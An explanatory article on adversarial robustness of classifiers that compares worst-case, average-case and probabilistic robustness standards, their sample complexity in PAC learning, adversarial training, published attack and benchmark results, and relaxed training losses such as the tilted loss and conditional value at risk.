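# Worst-case and average-case adversarial robustness, and what each costs to learn

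## What it means for a classifier to be robust

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. It is robust if it keeps giving the right label when the input changes slightly. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that neural networks that were very accurate on ordinary images could mislabel copies with changes too small for a person to see. Worst-case robustness requires the classifier to be right on every such change. Average-case and probabilistic robustness require it to be right on most of them, which is easier to achieve but gives less protection. Judging that tradeoff requires both mathematics and knowledge of what the classifier is for.

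A classifier h receives an input x whose correct label is y. The perturbation set U(x) contains the altered versions of x that somebody may present to h. For images, x is a list of p numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and U(x) usually contains every list within some distance r of x. Under the most common distance, each value may change by at most r.

### One input and a thousand perturbations

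Suppose U(x) contains just 1,000 altered versions of x, and h labels x correctly but mislabels 3 of the 1,000. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly h did on this one input, and its value depends on the standard of robustness.

The standard loss depends only on x, which h labels correctly, so it is 0. The average-case loss is the chance of an error on a random perturbation. If all 1,000 are equally likely, that is 3/1,000, or 0.003. The worst-case loss is 1 if h mislabels any perturbation, so it is 1 for this input and would still be 1 if h mislabelled all 1,000.

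Probabilistic robustness compares the failing share of x, the probability that h mislabels a randomly drawn perturbation, with a tolerance ρ. Here the failing share is 0.003. At ρ = 0.01, up to 10 of the 1,000 perturbations may fail, so the loss is 0. At ρ = 0.001, only one may fail, so the loss is 1.

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) describes the difference in terms of two adversaries. The usual adversary searches all of U(x) for a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong, and for this x it always finds one. The paper's "lazy adversary" draws a single perturbation at random, and for this x it succeeds three times in a thousand.

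### Four error rates

Nobody cares about one input for its own sake. Let D be the distribution that examples (x, y) come from, and let s(x, y) be the failing share of h on such an example. With Pr and E for the probability and the average over a random example from D, the four population errors are:

- Standard error: Pr[ h(x) ≠ y ]
- Average-case robust error: E[ s(x, y) ]
- Worst-case robust error: Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ]
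- Probabilistic robust error at level ρ: Pr[ s(x, y) > ρ ]

All four lines average over examples, including the worst-case error, which is the fraction of examples on which an exhaustive search would succeed. Only the average-case and probabilistic errors also average over perturbations, which they do inside s(x, y).

Two hypothetical classifiers show why it matters to distinguish worst-case from average-case robustness. Classifier A labels every original input correctly but mislabels 3 of the 1,000 perturbations of each one. Classifier B correctly labels 997 of every 1,000 examples and all their perturbations, but mislabels the other three examples and all of theirs.

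| Error | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.003 |
| Average-case | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Worst-case | 1 | 0.003 |
| Probabilistic, ρ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Probabilistic, ρ = 0.001 | 1 | 0.003 |

A and B have the same average-case error, because it adds up failures regardless of where they occur. The probabilistic error is lower for A at one tolerance and lower for B at the other.

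For any classifier, neither relaxed error can exceed the worst-case error, since a positive share of perturbations can fail only if at least one does. By Markov's inequality, the probabilistic error at level ρ is at most the average-case error divided by ρ. Conversely, the average-case error is at most ρ plus the probabilistic error. Bounding one relaxed error therefore gives some bound on the other, but none on the worst-case error, as classifier A shows.

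Papers do not always use these terms this way. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines adversarial robustness as the average, over inputs, of the smallest change that flips the label, and defines robustness to random noise separately. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) contrasts "mean-case" with "worst-case" robustness, but takes the mean and the worst case over the examples in a data set. Adversarial robustness in the first paper and both measures in the second concern the most harmful perturbation of each input, so "mean-case" robustness is not the same as average-case robustness.

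Computing the failing share also requires a probability distribution on U(x), whereas the worst-case standard needs only the set. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the probabilistic standard for classifiers, mostly uses the uniform distribution. Under a different distribution that gave the three harmful perturbations in the example half of the probability between them, the failing share would be 0.5 and h would fail at both tolerances. When p is large, a uniform draw from a ball almost never tests a perturbation much smaller than the maximum, because the ball's volume grows as the p-th power of its radius. For a small colour image with p = 3,072, the share of the volume that lies within 99 percent of the full radius from the centre is 0.99 to the power 3,072, or about 4 in 100 trillion.

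Setting ρ = 0 gives the worst-case standard when there are 1,000 equally likely perturbations, but it may not when perturbations are drawn uniformly from a continuous ball. A uniform draw has probability zero of hitting any particular point, so h could mislabel a few isolated points and still have a failing share of exactly 0. Robey and colleagues note this caveat, and add that for rich enough classes of classifiers the two optimal values can still coincide. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes several of the other losses that lie between the average and the worst case.

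The four errors can differ widely on real networks. Robey and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, and tested it with perturbations that shifted each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network labelled 94.38 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, and 91.31 percent of randomly perturbed ones. It met the probabilistic standard at ρ = 0.01 for 79.17 percent of the images. It labelled only 1.25 percent correctly under an attack that follows the gradient of the loss to search for a harmful perturbation. Such a search can miss harmful perturbations, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

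### Learning from examples

In practice, the distribution D is unknown. A learner, meaning any procedure that turns data into a classifier, has only m training examples drawn independently from D. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, defines success for such a learner. Given a class of classifiers, an excess error ε and a failure probability δ, the learner succeeds if, for every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples, it outputs a classifier whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner succeeds.

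*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) defines robust PAC learning by replacing the standard error with the worst-case robust error. Raman and colleagues do the same with the probabilistic error. In both versions, only the test examples are perturbed. If U(x) contains only x, the worst-case definition becomes the ordinary one, so a guarantee covering all perturbation sets needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning.

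The phrase "for every distribution D" applies to all the standards and adds a different kind of worst case, over data sources. The resulting sample complexity describes the hardest distribution for the class. On an easier distribution, two standards with the same sample complexity may need very different amounts of data.

**VC dimension.** The sample complexity depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points, some classifier in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of lecture notes, explains that a more powerful measure than the number of parameters is needed. For example, classifiers that output the sign of sin(ωx) have a single parameter,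 ω, but can fit arbitrarily many suitably placed points.

For example, a threshold on a line gives label 1 to every number at or above some t and label 0 to the rest. A single point can get either label, depending on t. With two points, no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger, so d = 1.

A halfspace in the plane gives label 1 to everything on one side of a straight line. The three corners of a triangle can get any combination of labels, because a line can cut off any one of them or leave all three together. No set of four points can get every combination. By Radon's theorem, any four points in the plane split into two groups whose convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes around them) overlap, and no straight line separates overlapping shapes. The VC dimension d is therefore 3, and the same argument in p dimensions gives d = p + 1. In ordinary PAC learning, a class is learnable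 exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the most obvious learner, picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Its robust counterpart, RERM, picks the one with the fewest worst-case robust errors, counting a training example as an error if the classifier mislabels any of its allowed perturbations.

Threshold classifiers illustrate the difference between ERM and RERM. Let the training data be the numbers 1 and 2 with label 0, and 5 and 6 with label 1. ERM may choose any threshold t above 2 and up to 5. If perturbations of up to r = 1 are allowed, the point 2 can move up to 3 and the point 5 down to 4, so RERM must choose t above 3 and at most 4. At r = 2, the point 2 can reach 4 and the point 5 can reach 3, so no threshold classifies both correctly under every allowed perturbation. Every threshold then makes exactly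 two robust errors on the four examples, including the thresholds that make no ordinary errors.

Nobody can carry out RERM exactly for neural networks. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats adversarial training, the standard practical method, as a heuristic for it. Adversarial training searches for a harmful perturbation of each training example and adjusts the network to label the perturbed example correctly. The search can miss the worst perturbation, and the adjustment uses a smooth substitute for the number of errors.

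**Proper and improper learners.** A proper learner, such as ERM or RERM, must output a member of the class. An improper learner may output any function, but it is still compared with the best classifier in the class. A typical improper output is a majority vote of classifiers from the class. A vote of three thresholds is just the middle threshold, but a vote of three halfspaces may not be a halfspace. For example, suppose three lines in the plane form a triangle, and each halfspace gives label 1 to the triangle's side of its line. Their majority vote gives label 0 only to the three wedges that extend outward from the triangle's corners, which no single halfspace can do. Allowing such votes has little effect on the amount of data needed for ordinary learning, but a large effect for robust learning.

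**Realizable and agnostic settings.** A problem is realizable if some classifier in the class has zero error under the chosen error measure, and agnostic if we don't assume such a classifier exists. Whether a problem is realizable can depend on the measure. Suppose the population consisted of the four labelled numbers above, all equally likely. The problem would be realizable by thresholds under the standard error and under the worst-case error at r = 1, but not at r = 2, where the lowest worst-case error of any threshold would be one half.

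### The classical rates

Ordinary learning requires on the order of d/ε examples in the realizable setting and d/ε² in the agnostic one, leaving out the terms that depend on δ. These rates are the baseline for measuring how many more examples robustness might require. Ignoring constants, a class with d = 10 and a target of ε = 0.01 needs on the order of 1,000 examples in the realizable setting and 100,000 in the agnostic one.

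The number of examples needed grows as d/ε because a learner cannot know labels it has never seen. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), which also treats the classical case, proves the lower bound using d + 1 points that the class shatters. One point has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. With d/(8ε) examples, about d/2 draws land on these rare points, so roughly half or more of them stay unseen. Because the class shatters the set, the learner cannot infer the unseen labels from the seen ones and can only guess. It will get about d/4 rare points wrong, each with probability 4ε/d, for a total error of about ε.

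Label noise accounts for the extra factor of 1/ε in the agnostic setting. Suppose the label at each of d shattered points is a coin flip biased by about ε towards 0 or 1. Finding the direction of the bias takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, and the learner has to do this for each of the d points.

In the agnostic setting, empirical risk minimization (ERM) achieves the optimal order of sample complexity, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) recall in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. In the realizable setting, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the textbook guarantee for every learner that fits the training data perfectly, which has an additional factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke (2015) removed that factor with a different learner in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. Because the factor is only logarithmic,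 ordinary learning theory can treat ERM as good enough for most purposes.

The realizable and agnostic rates are two ends of one scale. If L is the lowest error in the class, the best achievable excess error after m examples is of order √(L·d/m) + d/m, and *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) constructs a learner that attains the optimum for every L. Enlarging r can raise the lowest worst-case error in the class but never lower it. So even if the same formula held for robust learning, a larger r could move a problem from the fast realizable rate towards the slower agnostic one.

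### The points in dispute

Researchers dispute whether worst-case robustness needs more data than these classical rates. Until 2026, the best general upper bound on the data it needs grew exponentially with d. In preprints, Montasser and, independently, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*) have since proved that learners that predict by vote can match the classical realizable rate under any perturbation set. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the agnostic rate. These results don't settle how much data is needed for a single classifier, on a particular distribution, or under a limit on computation.

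More data cannot make a robust classifier accurate if even the best one in the hypothesis class is inaccurate. A classifier that must give the same label to every point in a ball around each input may have to mislabel some inputs near the boundary between classes. Advocates of the probabilistic standard claim that a small ρ recovers most of the lost accuracy.

Allowing a nonzero ρ reduces protection. The CIFAR-10 network met the probabilistic standard at ρ = 0.01 on nearly four images in five, but an attacker with access to its gradients could still defeat it on almost all of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the perturbations come from in deployment and how serious a failure would be. For a camera in fog, an engineer might estimate the distribution of perturbations from recordings and choose ρ accordingly. Spammers, however, rewrite a message until it gets past the filter,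 so a distribution fixed in advance is of little use in predicting what they will try next.

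## The case for requiring correctness on every perturbation

Some perturbations almost never occur at random but are easy to find deliberately. Researchers demonstrated this in 2013, and the argument for the worst-case standard is still based on it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimization routine that balances the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label. They found a change that fooled the network for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled some of the altered photographs "ostrich", though they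 looked unaltered to a person. They called such inputs adversarial examples.

They also compared perturbations found by search with random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, three small networks got about 2 percent of the unaltered test images wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate only to between 2.2 and 2.6 percent. Perturbations of about the same size found by search raised it to 100 percent. Noise about 16 times stronger, which left the digits hardly readable, still caused errors only about half the time. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" near almost every input, but said they did not know how common the pockets were.

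An attacker may not need access to the network. Perturbations made for one network caused an error rate of 5.9 percent on a second network trained on the other half of the data. Enlarging the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the second network's error rate to 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise of the same size.

Computer-security researchers were already studying people who try to evade classifiers. In work that first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack only increased the counts. It followed the gradient of the classifier's score towards "legitimate". Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough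 to evade a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold. Attackers who could not see the classifier and instead trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but this apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack's search. The networks' scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known legitimate ones, the attack made progress again.

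### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work starts from. Write θ for the network's weights and L(θ, z, y) for a smooth measure of how badly the network does on input z with correct label y. The objective is to choose θ so as to minimize

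E[ max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues stress that a small value of this objective guarantees robustness against every allowed attack, including those not yet invented. The usual choice of L is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network mislabels z, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 therefore means that at most about 10 percent of examples have an allowed perturbation that the network mislabels.

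The training procedure only approximates the inner maximum. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value free to move by up to 8 steps out of 255, it went as follows for each training image:

1. Start from a random point in U(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, and move each value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Bring any value that has moved more than 8 from the original back to that limit. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times.
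4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting image, keeping the original label.

The search in steps 1 to 3 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Step 4 might not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem implies that it does reduce this loss if the loss is continuously differentiable and the search has found a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

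To check whether PGD was missing worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that the experiment could not rule out isolated perturbations with a far higher loss.

Their adversarially trained wide CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent after ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack fell from 56.1 percent against a single gradient step to 50.0 percent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent against twenty. Some networks large enough to learn the ordinary task were too small for adversarial training and predicted the same class for every image.

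### Why rarity under random draws is not enough

Much of the gap between searching for a harmful perturbation and sampling perturbations at random comes from the number of dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who knows the weights and may change each value by up to r can shift the total by 3,072r by pushing every value in the harmful direction. Independent, uniform random changes between −r and r mostly cancel out, so the shift in the total has a standard deviation of only r√(3,072/3), or 32r.

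Suppose an image's total lies 640r from the threshold. A random perturbation would have to shift the total by at least 20 standard deviations to change the label, which by Hoeffding's inequality happens less than once in 10^28 draws. The attacker can change the label with about a fifth of the permitted change. The image therefore meets the probabilistic standard at any practical tolerance ρ but fails the worst-case standard. Neural networks are not linear, but their gradients give an attacker similar information near each input. The rarity of label-changing perturbations does protect against someone who can only try perturbations at random.

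*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons for studying worst cases. The first is security. The second applies even without an attacker. Real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict, and random testing barely distinguishes a system that fails once in a billion times from one that never fails, since a million tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the difference. If a capable attacker searches for a failure and can't find one, that is strong evidence that chance won't produce one either. The third reason is scientific. Machines match people on many recognition tasks but do far worse under attack, which suggests that they make decisions in a fundamentally different way. Carlini and colleagues add that people under time pressure also fall for some adversarial examples.

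The second reason is that the worst-case standard, unlike the relaxed ones, needs no distribution on U(x). A classifier's worst-case error equals the highest average-case error that any distribution of perturbations could cause, because a distribution can put all its weight on a perturbation the classifier gets wrong, wherever one exists. If the worst-case error is 5 percent, the average-case error is at most 5 percent, whether the perturbations in U(x) come from a new sensor or an attacker.

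For the same reason, the bound still holds when the source of perturbations changes. Biggio and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers such as spammers break the usual assumption of a stationary distribution. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) frame the issue as a matter of who moves first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's classifier produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and retrain. If the attacker instead studies the classifier before choosing perturbations, there is no fixed distribution to sample.

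The bound holds only for examples drawn from the distribution D, because the worst-case error is still an average over D. An attacker who can choose the starting image will submit one of the three in a thousand that classifier B, from the earlier table, always gets wrong. This is a serious gap for spam filtering, since the spammer writes the original message as well as the altered versions.

### The objection to the norm ball

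Gilmer and colleagues have a more basic objection to how researchers apply the standard. Nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumed that the attacker starts from a randomly drawn input and can move it by at most a fixed distance, so that U(x) is a ball under some norm. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to keep the change undetectable, but found no compelling example.

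Gilmer and colleagues use the stop sign as their main example. Many papers motivate small perturbations with an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Such an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations better but does worse on unaltered signs.

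Other attackers aren't confined to the ball either. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because viewers don't mind. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working. Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye, but for most images it is a large change under the usual norms.

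Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. (Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is narrower than it may look.) They call the norm-ball model "highly limited" but defend it as precise enough to make claims of robustness falsifiable. They also argue that a classifier that fails within the ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, although robustness within the ball doesn't imply robustness to those attacks.

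That reply justifies the ball as a minimum test for research, but it doesn't justify choosing a classifier for deployment by its score on that test. It also doesn't answer the point about unaltered stop signs. But the objection is to one choice of U(x), and the worst-case standard allows any other. The set used in the PDF attack followed from the file format and allowed additions but not removals. Sets like "every program that still does the same damage" would be closer to the real threat, though they are much harder to define and search. Tolerating rare failures doesn't avoid the problem either, because the failure rate under uniform draws from a ball depends on the same arbitrary ball and also on an arbitrary distribution.

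### Where worst-case accuracy stands

Reported worst-case accuracies have been unreliable. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that proved weaker than their inventors had claimed. Researchers can estimate average-case error by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand perturbations, as Carlini and colleagues note, but a worst-case test has to rely on an attack, and a weak attack makes the network appear more robust than it is.

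Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2021), to deal with this. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts a lower score if an attack tailored to that network produces one. "Clean" accuracy in the table below is accuracy on unaltered images. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

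| Network | Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, retested | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in April 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best listed | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Highest AutoAttack score | ImageNet | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The first three rows come from an early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, and the ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Robust networks have improved on CIFAR-10, and the best one is now nearly as accurate on clean images as the ordinary network in the table, but the attacks still defeat it on about a quarter of the test images. All the robust accuracies are upper bounds.

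The ImageNet figure is especially uncertain because that network uses MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse network scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but RobustBench lists it second because a tailored attack cut the score to 73.10 percent. RobustBench records a similar drop on CIFAR-100, from 44.78 to 42.25 percent. A similar attack might well take a couple of points off the ImageNet score. The leaderboard may also be out of date, since Bunzel found no network on it from after 2024.

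The leading CIFAR-10 network used the dataset's 50,000 training images plus 300 million synthetic ones, which is 6,000 times as many. The best CIFAR-100 network used 50 million synthetic images. These figures don't prove that worst-case robustness requires so much data, since a different training method might need less.

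## The case for tolerating rare failures

Protecting a classifier against the last few perturbations can be far harder than protecting it against all the others. The previous section's linear classifier on 3,072 colour values shows how large the difference can be. Uniform random changes shift its total with a standard deviation of 32r.

To meet the probabilistic standard at ρ = 0.01, an image's total must lie about 74r from the threshold on the correct side, because 1 percent of random shifts exceed 2.33 standard deviations in the harmful direction. The required distance rises to 152r if ρ is one in a million, and to 3,072r under the worst-case standard. Protecting against the last millionth of perturbations therefore accounts for 95 percent of the worst-case margin, and an image that falls even slightly short of that margin counts as a failure.

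Robey and colleagues argue that neural networks have a similar problem. They cite evidence that adversarial examples occupy regions of small volume around the inputs, and infer that adversarial training gives too much weight to rare perturbations because it doesn't distinguish them from common ones. They also prove that a positive ρ removes nearly all of the drop in accuracy for some problems in high dimensions, and greatly reduces the number of training examples needed for others.

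The worst-case standard makes no sense for some sources of perturbation. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size. An improbable enough draw could turn any image into any other, so no useful classifier could be right on every draw. An engineer could cut the noise off at some radius, but choosing the radius would still mean deciding which rare perturbations to ignore.

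### Precedents in planning and algorithm analysis

Robey and colleagues took the idea from fields where the same difficulty had already arisen. One was chance-constrained optimization, which operations researchers developed in the 1950s for decisions that depend on an unknown quantity such as future demand. Suppose a depot needs 100 tonnes of fuel on most days but 1,000 tonnes on one day in 200. It must hold 1,000 tonnes to cover demand every day, but only 100 to meet a chance constraint that requires it to cover demand with a probability of at least 99 percent. Whether the smaller stock is acceptable depends on what happens when the fuel runs out. Probabilistic robustness puts a chance constraint on each input, with ρ as the permitted probability of failure.

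The other precedent, smoothed analysis, comes from the theory of algorithms. The simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear optimization problems, is fast in practice, but theorists have constructed problems on which it takes exponentially many steps. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the discrepancy by adding a little random noise to the numbers in a problem. They proved that, for a version of the simplex method, the expected number of steps is then polynomial for every starting problem. Hard problems are so isolated that a slight random change almost always produces an easier one.

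This second precedent only partly supports the relaxed standard, because the order of events is different. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the problem and noise is added afterwards. An attacker who searches for a harmful perturbation moves last and can submit one that works, however rare such perturbations are. The comparison is better when nobody chooses the perturbation, or when noise outside the attacker's control is added after the attacker's choice.

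### Three losses between the average and the maximum

When each perturbation is simply right or wrong, the failing share is all that a relaxed standard needs. Training requires something smoother, such as the cross-entropy loss, which gives every perturbation a number. Let ℓ be the loss on a perturbation drawn at random from U(x). The average-case objective uses the mean of ℓ and the worst-case objective uses its maximum. Three other ways of summarizing ℓ lie between them:

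- L^q norm: ( E[ ℓ^q ] )^(1/q), for q of at least 1
- Tilted loss: (1/t) · ln E[ e^(tℓ) ], for t above 0
- ρ-essential supremum: the smallest number u for which Pr[ ℓ > u ] ≤ ρ

In each case the learner computes the summary for every training example and then minimizes the average over examples.

Rice and colleagues proposed the L^q norm of the losses as a measure between the average and the worst case. At q = 1 it is the mean. Increasing q raises the losses to a higher power, which gives more weight to the largest ones, so the norm approaches the maximum as q grows.

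The tilted loss does something similar with exponentials. It approaches the mean as its parameter t approaches 0 and the maximum as t grows, and *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that it never falls as t rises. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) connects it with the entropic risk that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the losses on different training examples. A positive t increases the influence of the examples that the model fits worst, and a negative t reduces it, which helps when those examples are corrupted. Robey and colleagues write the same formula for the perturbations of a single example.

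The paper's chosen measure is the ρ-essential supremum, which sets aside the worst perturbations, up to a share ρ of them, and takes the largest loss among the rest.

Suppose U(x) contains ten equally likely perturbations with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 4.0. If there are only two classes, a loss above ln 2, or about 0.69, means a wrong label, so the classifier gets only the last perturbation wrong. The three summaries are:

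| q | L^q norm | t | Tilted loss | ρ | ρ-essential supremum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | near 0 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 10 | 3.77 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 100 | 3.98 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| infinite | 4.00 | infinite | 4.00 | 0 | 4.0 |

For q = 2, the squared losses sum to 16.62, and the largest loss contributes 16 of that. Their mean is 1.662, and the square root of the mean is 1.29. For t = 1, the exponentials of the losses average 6.60, and the natural logarithm of that average is 1.89. For ρ = 0.1, one loss in ten may exceed u, so u can be as low as 0.5.

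The L^q norm and the tilted loss climb gradually towards 4, whereas the ρ-essential supremum jumps from 0.5 to 4 when ρ drops below 0.1. If the largest loss were 400 instead of 4, the L^q norm and the tilted loss would rise at every setting, but the ρ-essential supremum at ρ = 0.1 would still be 0.5.

At ρ = 0.5, the ρ-essential supremum is the median, 0.2, well below the mean of 0.6. Robey and colleagues state that the median and mean are equal if the distribution of perturbations is symmetric, as the uniform and Gaussian distributions are. This isn't generally true, because symmetric perturbations can produce skewed losses. For example, if a perturbation is a single number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the loss is its square, the mean loss is 1/3 and the median is 1/4. The error matters little to their argument, since they are interested in values of ρ close to zero.

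### Why ρ is easier to interpret

An engineer who can accept errors on one perturbation in a hundred sets ρ = 0.01, but has no comparable rule for choosing q or t. In the first section's example, the classifier mislabels 3 of 1,000 perturbations of an input. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the L^q norm is 0.56 at q = 10, and the tilted loss is 0.42 at t = 10. The engineer can't tell from either figure whether three failures in a thousand are too many.

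Robey and colleagues go slightly too far when they say there is no clear relationship between q or t and the robustness of the resulting classifier. By Markov's inequality, if the L^q norm of the loss at q = 10 is 0.3 for some example, then at most about 0.02 percent of its perturbations can have a loss above 0.69, and a similar bound holds for the tilted loss. But the bound depends on the loss after training, so it doesn't help anyone choose q beforehand.

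The meaning of q also changes with the number of dimensions. Suppose U(x) is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and a smaller cube half as wide contains all the harmful perturbations, each with the same loss. The smaller cube takes up 1/2^3,072 of the volume. The L^q norm multiplies the loss by that fraction raised to the power 1/q, so even at q = 1,000 the norm is 12 percent of the maximum loss.

Rice and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in real networks. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the average loss under random perturbations of up to 0.03 per colour value was 0.45. They estimated the L^q norm of the loss at 4.99 for q = 1,000. A projected gradient descent attack reached an average loss of 18.14.

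They also found that the choice of q can decide which of two networks looks better. An adversarially trained network had a higher loss than the ordinary one at q = 1 (0.73 compared with 0.45) but a lower loss at q = 10 (0.73 compared with 0.84). Choosing between them requires a reason to prefer one value of q, and it's hard to see what that reason would be.

Large values of q and t also cause computational problems. When q is large, a random sample rarely includes the perturbations that dominate the L^q norm. With 500 random draws, Rice and colleagues estimated the norm at q = 1,000 to be only 1.22. They got the higher figure of 4.99 from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random walk through U(x) that uses the gradient of the loss. The walk starts by sampling perturbations from their original distribution and gradually shifts towards those with higher losses. The estimate is the geometric mean of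 the losses along the way.

Training a network this way requires running such a walk for every training image. Rice and colleagues got encouraging results on MNIST's handwritten digits, but found CIFAR-10 much harder because of the computation.

The tilted loss is easier to estimate but harder to minimize. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the original losses, the maximum curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to t when t is large. Gradient descent then needs smaller steps to remain stable. Robey and colleagues report that gradients become unstable at large t when they train deep networks.

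The ρ-essential supremum can be applied to data distributions as well as perturbations. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, has a chapter on minimizing a quantile of the risk across distributions, so that a classifier is likely to do well on data from a source it wasn't trained on.

### Training with conditional value at risk

The ρ-essential supremum is a quantile of the loss, the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. In finance, this quantity is called value at risk. A bank whose one-day value at risk at the 1 percent level is $10 million expects to lose more than that on at most one day in a hundred.

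Quantiles are hard to minimize directly. In the list of ten losses, the quantile at ρ = 0.1 depends only on the loss of 0.5. Cutting the largest loss from 4.0 to 0.6 would correct the one wrong label but leave the quantile unchanged. Its gradient therefore contains no information about the perturbation that fails.

Robey and colleagues instead minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction ρ of the losses. For the ten losses, CVaR is 4.0 at ρ = 0.1, which covers only the largest loss, and 2.25 at ρ = 0.2, which covers the largest two. It falls to 1.08 at ρ = 0.5 and to the overall mean, 0.6, at ρ = 1.

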